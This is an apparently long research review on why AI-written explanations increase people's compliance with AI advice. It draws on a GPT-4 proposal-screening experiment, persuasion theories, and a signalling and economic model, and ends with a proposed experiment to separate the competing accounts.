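*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 participants screened 48 real submissions to a 2024 health equity competition, deciding which met the minimum standard for the next stage. They made 3,002 decisions in all, according to *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025).

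Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. The researchers describe the narratives as plausible justifications that do not show how GPT-4 reached its recommendation.

With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Narratives had no detectable further effect when GPT-4 recommended advancing a proposal or rejecting it on objective grounds, such as a fact the screener could verify. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, such as a lack of novelty, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a narrative.

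Several things probably explain why narratives increased rejections in particular. GPT-4 had to name the criteria a rejected proposal failed, so it could give a specific objection in a narrative for rejection. In a narrative for advancing a proposal, it could mostly report only that nothing was wrong. One serious failing can also be enough to reject a proposal, while advancing it takes more than a single strength. And screeners can check a factual objection against the application, but a claim that an idea isn't novel is harder to check.

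The researchers think screeners let the narrative replace their own checking. In a later summary, Lane and colleagues report that screeners agreed more when a narrative was persuasive and consistent across the criteria, and conclude that the screeners used coherence as a shortcut. Coherence depends on both form and content, so this finding does not show that any rationale would have worked.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper, which compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations improved the quality of decisions when given alone, but not when given with narratives. Narratives substantially increased false negatives, meaning proposals that the screeners rejected but the panel would have advanced. These errors are hard to correct because later judges never see the rejected proposals.

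A general rise in compliance would not normally cancel the benefit of the recommendations. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 100 proposals and the panel agrees about 70 of them. If narratives raise compliance from 60% to 72% for all 100, screeners make 8.4 more correct rejections and 3.6 more wrong ones, so their decisions improve overall. To cancel the benefit, narratives must have raised compliance disproportionately where GPT-4 was wrong. That is consistent with the researchers' finding that narratives suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects the AI's advice.

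The panel is also an imperfect standard, since experts can disagree about whether an idea is promising. In the later summary, the researchers raise the concern that narratives may have led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential, but they do not present this as an established result.

### Expertise and stakes

Narratives affected the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners similarly. But the researchers counted employees, financial sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts. A sponsor may know the competition well but know little about health, so the result does not show that health specialists would be as easy to sway.

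The difference from the skin study may also depend on what the experts had to judge. Physicians learn facts in training that can contradict an explanation, while experience judging proposals gives a less firm basis for deciding whether an idea is novel. Mouse-tracking data from the screening experiment offer some support for this. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its advice overruled it more often, especially when it had given a narrative. However, screeners who already doubted the advice may have clicked more to find grounds for overruling it.

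These experiments provide less evidence about stakes. The skin study took place online, and a wrong diagnosis harmed no patient. The medical students could lose some of their pay, and the screeners assessed real submissions, but none of these experiments compared low and high stakes on the same task. The maze experiments varied the reward for a correct answer, but all their explanations were informative. To test Langer's prediction that the presence effect shrinks as the stakes rise, researchers would need to run the three-condition design at different stakes.

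## Why a reason might persuade apart from what it says

The main experiments measured different things, and few could isolate more than one effect. In the table, "not separable" marks experiments that compared an explanation with no explanation but had no placebic group, so they could not distinguish the effect of an explanation's presence from the effect of its content.

| Experiment | Placebic control | Measured | Presence | Form | Content |
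|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues, photocopier | yes | letting someone go first | perhaps, for small favours | not tested | perhaps, for large favours |
| Key and colleagues, photocopier | yes | letting someone go first | yes | not tested | almost none |
| Heino and colleagues, text messages | no | time wearing a sensor | not separable, total near zero | not tested | not separable |
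| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, neuroscience | circular text, but every group read an explanation | rated quality | not tested | yes | yes |
| Eiband and colleagues, diet app | yes, but it included a promise | meal choice, ratings | unclear for choice, yes for ratings | not tested | none detected |
| Shymanski and colleagues, chess | yes | puzzle scores, satisfaction | during practice only | not tested | yes, on the test |
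| Shymanski and colleagues, Social Security | yes | errors, satisfaction | none detected for errors | not tested | yes for errors, none detected for satisfaction |
| Nourani and colleagues, cats and dogs | no, meaningless boxes | expected accuracy | not separable, meaningless boxes lowered it | not tested | yes |
| Sergeeva and colleagues, health claims | no, implausible text | changes of belief | little or none | not tested | yes |
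| Bansal and colleagues, reviews and law questions | no | correct decisions | not separable | not tested | not separable |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | no | agreement | not separable | not tested | some, from contradictions |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | no, but unwieldy lists came close | accepting wrong advice | none detected with lists | yes, paths beat lists | yes, when easy to check |
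| Danry and colleagues, headlines | no | belief | not separable | not tested | some, from logical validity |
| Steyvers and colleagues, model answers | no | confidence | not separable | perhaps, from length | not separable |
| Marusich and colleagues, predictions about people | no | following advice | not separable | none detected from forceful wording | not separable |
| Chen and colleagues, hiring | no | agreement | not separable | none detected from extra length | not separable |
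| Park and colleagues, moral verdicts | no | agreement | not tested | none detected from tone | yes |
| Xu and colleagues, skin images | no | accuracy | not separable | not tested | not separable |
| Khanna and colleagues, diagnosis | no | beliefs | not separable | not tested | not separable |
| Lane and colleagues, proposals | no | following advice | not separable | not tested | not separable |

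The few experiments with a placebic control had mixed results. An empty reason got people a turn at the photocopier in Key's replication and raised ratings of the diet app, but it didn't help people learn when to claim Social Security. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have offered several relevant accounts, which differ on when an empty reason should work.

### Cues and arguments

One family of theories explains persuasion by how hard people think. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo define elaboration as how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to the issue. People who think hard respond mainly to the merits of the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. Those who think little take the peripheral route, relying on simple cues such as an attractive speaker,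 an expert source or the number of arguments.

People need both motivation and ability to take the central route. When people get advice from an AI, higher stakes give them a reason to think but not the knowledge to judge an explanation. A layperson frightened by a mole may read an explanation three times and still have little to judge it by except how thorough it looks.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, similarly distinguishes between examining a message's arguments and applying a rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right. She expects people to use the rule when saving effort matters more to them than being right. Being right can matter because of the consequences for other people, as in her example of a juror reaching a verdict. On her account, we would expect a doctor to examine an AI's reasons even though the patient bears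 most of the harm. The photocopier theory left this case unclear.

Chaiken's *The Heuristic Model of Persuasion* lists a message's length and its number of arguments among the cues people use. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests that people may learn that length implies strength if strong messages have usually been longer and more detailed.

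Petty and Cacioppo tested this idea in a 1984 experiment that varied the number of arguments separately from their quality. A Japanese summary, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments"), describes the design. Participants read a message about introducing a graduation exam either the next year or in ten years. Each message had three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak according to a pilot study but similar in other respects, such as how hard they were to understand. They then rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

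When the exam was ten years away, people's attitudes depended on the number of arguments, not their quality. Readers were more involved when it was only a year away, and for them quality mattered but number alone did not. Extra arguments made these readers more persuaded if the arguments were strong and less persuaded if they were weak.

Nine arguments contain more information than three, so if nine persuade more, that is not necessarily an effect of form. But the study also varied the strength of the arguments. If the uninvolved readers had been weighing the information, strong arguments should have moved them more than weak ones. They didn't, which suggests that these readers were responding to the number of arguments. Still, even a weak argument says something, and the study compared three arguments with nine, so it doesn't by itself show that one empty reason persuades more than no reason.

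The evidence from similar experiments is mixed. In Chaiken's 1980 experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some expected to discuss that topic later, and others a different one. The number of arguments affected only the first group, the more involved readers, whereas in 1984 it affected uninvolved readers. Chaiken's uninvolved readers were swayed by whether the administrator had said he liked working with undergraduates. Perhaps that cue was easier to use, or perhaps six arguments don't look like many.

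A 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, made students' involvement more realistic by letting them vote on their final exam questions. It compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found that the number of arguments had no significant overall effect. The theory predicts an effect mainly for uninvolved readers, so this result doesn't refute or support it.

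This research also has a problem with how it defines a good argument. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this definition protects the theory from being disproved. If strong arguments failed to persuade careful readers better than weak ones, researchers could decide that the arguments had not been strong after all.

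Several of the AI experiments fit this account. For example, Steyvers and colleagues found an effect of longer explanations, and Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced overreliance. The account based on the effort of checking, which Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes, is close to Chaiken's view that people weigh effort against reliability. But if people took length as a sign of strength, extensive reasoning should have been more persuasive than brief reasoning in the hiring experiment, and it wasn't. Key's result on need for cognition also fits poorly, because Petty and Cacioppo list that trait among the things that motivate people to think.

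The source of a message can be a cue too. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that the source's expertise mattered most when an issue had little personal relevance, and the quality of the arguments mattered most when it had a lot. This may help explain why an AI's verdict, given without a reason, moved so many people in the experiments by Sergeeva and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues, since people could simply defer to the AI.

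### A reason as evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division between cues and arguments. They treat both as evidence from which a person draws a conclusion. "An expert recommends it" supports a recommendation if experts are usually right, just as a fact about the product supports it if the fact bears on quality. They accept that people think harder about some evidence than other evidence, but they think the process is the same in both cases.

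The existence of a reason can be evidence in the same way. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time. She can give a coherent reason for 80% of her right answers but only 30% of her wrong ones, because it is harder to explain something that isn't so. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right and 48 of those come with a coherent reason. Another 40 are wrong and 12 of those do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer with a reason is right is

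0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8.

The listener learns something from the fact that the adviser could explain herself, even if he can't judge the details. Economists call this a signal. Giving no reason is also a signal, since only 12 of the 40 answers without a reason (30%) are right.

The signal depends on the gap between 80% and 30%. A language model that writes a coherent reason for 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones gives almost no signal:

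0.6 × 0.98 / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.61.

Someone who treats the model like the human adviser will be 80% confident in advice that warrants only 61% confidence. The habit made sense with human advisers, but it misleads him here because fluent reasons now take little effort to produce. These figures are invented, but Khanna and colleagues described a real contrast of this kind between people's explanations and GPT-4's.

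Signalling explains the effect of a coherent reason better than the effect of an empty one. Anyone can say "because it is the best option", whether they are right or wrong, so a listener who examines that sentence should learn nothing from it. For an empty reason to persuade by its presence, people would have to notice that a reason was given but not that giving it took no knowledge. That makes the signalling account similar to Chaiken's, except that people who use a reason as evidence should stop doing so once they learn that the adviser gives reasons just as readily when it is wrong.

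In an experiment, the researchers decide who gets an explanation, so its presence is not evidence of whether the advice is right. Participants usually don't know this, so they can reasonably treat its presence as evidence, and their response will look like an effect of mere presence.

The study by Kim and colleagues fits this account because many participants couldn't check the answers themselves. Liu's finding that placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them also fits if people already suspect that machines produce reasons easily. The study by Pias and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the account, because a placebic explanation from an AI classifier substantially increased agreement.

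### Courtesy

A reason may also work because giving one is polite. Someone who asks to use the copier first and gives a reason, even a poor one, acknowledges that the other person's time matters, so refusing her may feel rude. Miller stresses that explanations are social, in that people pass on knowledge in conversation and tailor what they say to what they think the listener believes. A listener in such an exchange may feel some obligation to cooperate.

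Drawing on Langer's work on mindlessness, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply such social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know that computers have no feelings to hurt. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Nass, people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. In an experiment published in 1999 by Nass, Moon and Paul Carney, people rated a computer more favourably when they answered on that computer than when they answered elsewhere. If people were being polite to the diet app in this way, they should rate it lower when they answer on paper.

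It is uncertain how well these findings apply today. Evelien Heyselaar repeated an early experiment about 30 years later and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as they would a person. People may still be polite to chatbots, because chatbots hold conversations, which desktop computers mostly do not.

Politeness also doesn't necessarily make people believe what they're told. In an experiment by Eun-Ju Lee (2010), people liked a computer that flattered them more than one that made generic comments, but they were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The extra suspicion disappeared when they did a second task at the same time. People seem to have needed attention to doubt the computer, but not to enjoy the flattery.

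This account best fits the photocopier study, where agreeing was a small kindness to someone present. It could also explain why ratings of software sometimes improve when decisions don't. It does little to explain why irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation seem better, or why a medical student paid for accuracy would revise a probability, because nobody in those cases would be offended if the reader was unimpressed.

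### The feeling of understanding

People often accept an explanation when it gives them a sense of understanding. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this sense is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, because biases such as hindsight and overconfidence can also produce it. Once people know an outcome, for instance, it can seem to follow naturally from almost any story about its cause.

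Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in the same year how easily people overestimate their understanding. They asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then asked them to write out step by step how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Ratings fell more for devices than for facts such as the capitals of countries, where people can more easily tell whether they know the answer. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

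Their participants were judging knowledge they thought they already had, not an explanation they had just read. But a reader could make the same mistake with an explanation that mentions the right kind of thing without saying how it works, as irrelevant neuroscience does. The diet app's placebic text seems to have had a similar effect.

Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so they do not always prefer the most likely explanation. A reader may be more satisfied by a tidy story about one applicant than by "The model chose this because 83% of similar cases turned out this way," even when the statistic is better evidence.

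This account explains ratings better than behaviour. Satisfaction and reliance did not rise and fall together in several experiments, including those on nurse scheduling and the song contest. A feeling of understanding may therefore mainly affect what people do next. A reader who feels she understands may stop looking before she finds the mistake, which would fit the drop in follow-up questions that Kim and colleagues found.

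The account also differs from Koehler's, in which one-sided thinking leads readers to real evidence for a claim. A reader with a false sense of understanding may not have found any evidence.

### People as critics of other people's reasons

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue, in a 2011 paper and their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with others. On their account, people are lazy and biased when they produce reasons for their own views, but more demanding when someone else tries to persuade them. If listeners accepted any reason, speakers could mislead them freely, and listening to reasons would not have been worthwhile.

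In a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and colleagues, people solved reasoning problems and justified their answers. They were later shown what seemed to be other participants' answers and arguments, but for one problem the answer and argument were their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was bad. Mercier and Dan Sperber also cite experiments in which groups solve logical puzzles that most individuals get wrong, because a person with the right answer can convince the others.

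On this view, the content of a reason should matter a great deal and its mere presence very little. The moral verdicts study fits this prediction, as do the results for implausible health explanations and for fallacious comments without a label.

Mercier and Sperber's theory does not easily explain why people judged the same comments so much more leniently when told that a human had written them. They could reply that people also use trust in the source to decide how closely to check an argument, and that evaluating an argument well requires relevant knowledge. A layperson can spot a contradiction about the population of Brazil, but not always a false statement about a lesion. A well-written argument could therefore mislead people under their theory, though it would do so through its content.

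### When showing reasons makes advice less persuasive

The accounts so far all explain why a reason might help. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an economic model to show how revealing an AI's reasons can make even a perfectly rational person less likely to follow the AI.

Li and colleagues distinguish two causes of disagreement between a person and an AI. In an attention difference, the AI has noticed something the person missed, such as a clause in a contract. In a comprehension difference, both have seen the same facts but interpreted them differently, as when a hiring manager sees a gap in a candidate's employment as a warning and the AI gives it no weight. People should defer readily to the AI when they have missed something, but they should defer on a matter of interpretation only if they think the AI has better judgement.

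Suppose a scan can show a sign on its left side, its right side, both or neither. Only one side matters for each patient, and the patient is ill exactly when the sign appears on that side. Nobody knows for certain which side matters. Each side shows the sign in 40% of patients. When a sign is present, the doctor notices it 60% of the time and the AI 90%, and neither sees signs that aren't there. The doctor correctly identifies the side that matters 80% of the time, and the AI 75%. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.

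The doctor sees a sign only on the left and thinks the right side matters. She puts the chance of illness at 37% and decides the patient is healthy. The AI classifies the patient as ill.

| What the doctor learns about the AI's reasons | Chance that the patient is ill | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| It saw a sign only on the left, and thinks the left matters | 44% | healthy |
| It saw a sign on the right | 100% | ill |
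| Nothing | 68% | ill |

If the AI saw a sign on the right, the doctor can be certain, because both sides then show a sign and the answer is the same whichever side counts. If the AI saw only what she saw, she trusts her own interpretation. Without the AI's reasons, she doesn't know which case she is in, so she has to average over both. There is a 42% chance that the AI saw a sign on the right, which makes the average probability 68%, enough to change her mind. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect. It is stronger for people who know they tend to miss things.

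Hiding the reasons makes this doctor follow the AI every time, but lowers her accuracy from 74% to 68%. Li and colleagues find that hiding reasons can improve decisions when people care about looking competent. In their model, skilled people have good grounds to trust their own interpretation, so less skilled people ignore the AI to look skilled. When the reasons are hidden, skilled people also follow the AI more often, and following it becomes less embarrassing. Hiding reasons can also lead people to gather more evidence, because they can't settle a disagreement by inspecting what the AI relied on.

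In this model, an empty explanation should have no effect because it tells the doctor nothing new. The physicians' smaller gain from explained advice in the skin study would fit the idea that reasons can reduce persuasion, but the difference was not significant. The proposal competition fits the model poorly because its narratives increased compliance when GPT-4 objected on subjective grounds, where revealed reasons should help least under the model. However, those narratives argued for the recommendation, while the AI in the model only reveals the information it had and how it weighed it.

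### An experiment to separate the accounts

Several accounts can explain the same increase in agreement, so a useful experiment would vary the conditions under which an empty reason should work. It could start with difficult two-choice questions and an adviser who is right 60% of the time. One group would see the answer with a neutral sentence, such as "The answer to this question appears below." Another would see the answer with an empty reason of the same length, and a third would see it with an informative reason. The neutral sentence would remove the difference in length that made the original photocopier comparison ambiguous.

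The researchers could then repeat the comparison with one change at a time. They could pay much more for correct answers, or tell participants that the adviser gives reasons just as often for wrong answers as for right ones. They could replace the program with a human adviser who sees each decision, while giving participants the same information about the adviser's record. Or they could ask participants to say how the reason supports the answer before deciding. The table gives the expected change in the presence effect, assuming the effect exists.

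| Account | Higher pay | Warning about wrong answers | Watching human adviser | Saying how the reason supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | smaller, if people can judge the reason | little change | little change | smaller |
| Signalling | little change | disappears | little change | smaller, if people see that the reason took no knowledge |
| Courtesy | smaller | little change | larger | little change |
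| Felt understanding | little change | little change | little change | smaller |

Mercier and Sperber would expect little or no presence effect among people who can judge the reason, and the rational doctor in the economic model should show none. The informative group is included to check that participants read the explanations at all. If informative reasons didn't help them either, finding no presence effect would mean little.

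Such an experiment would have to be large. If an empty reason raised agreement from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming one decision per person and the usual 5% significance level. To show that a warning removed the effect, they would need about 3,140 in each of four groups. They could use fewer people by collecting several decisions from each, provided the analysis accounted for the tendency of one person's decisions to be similar.
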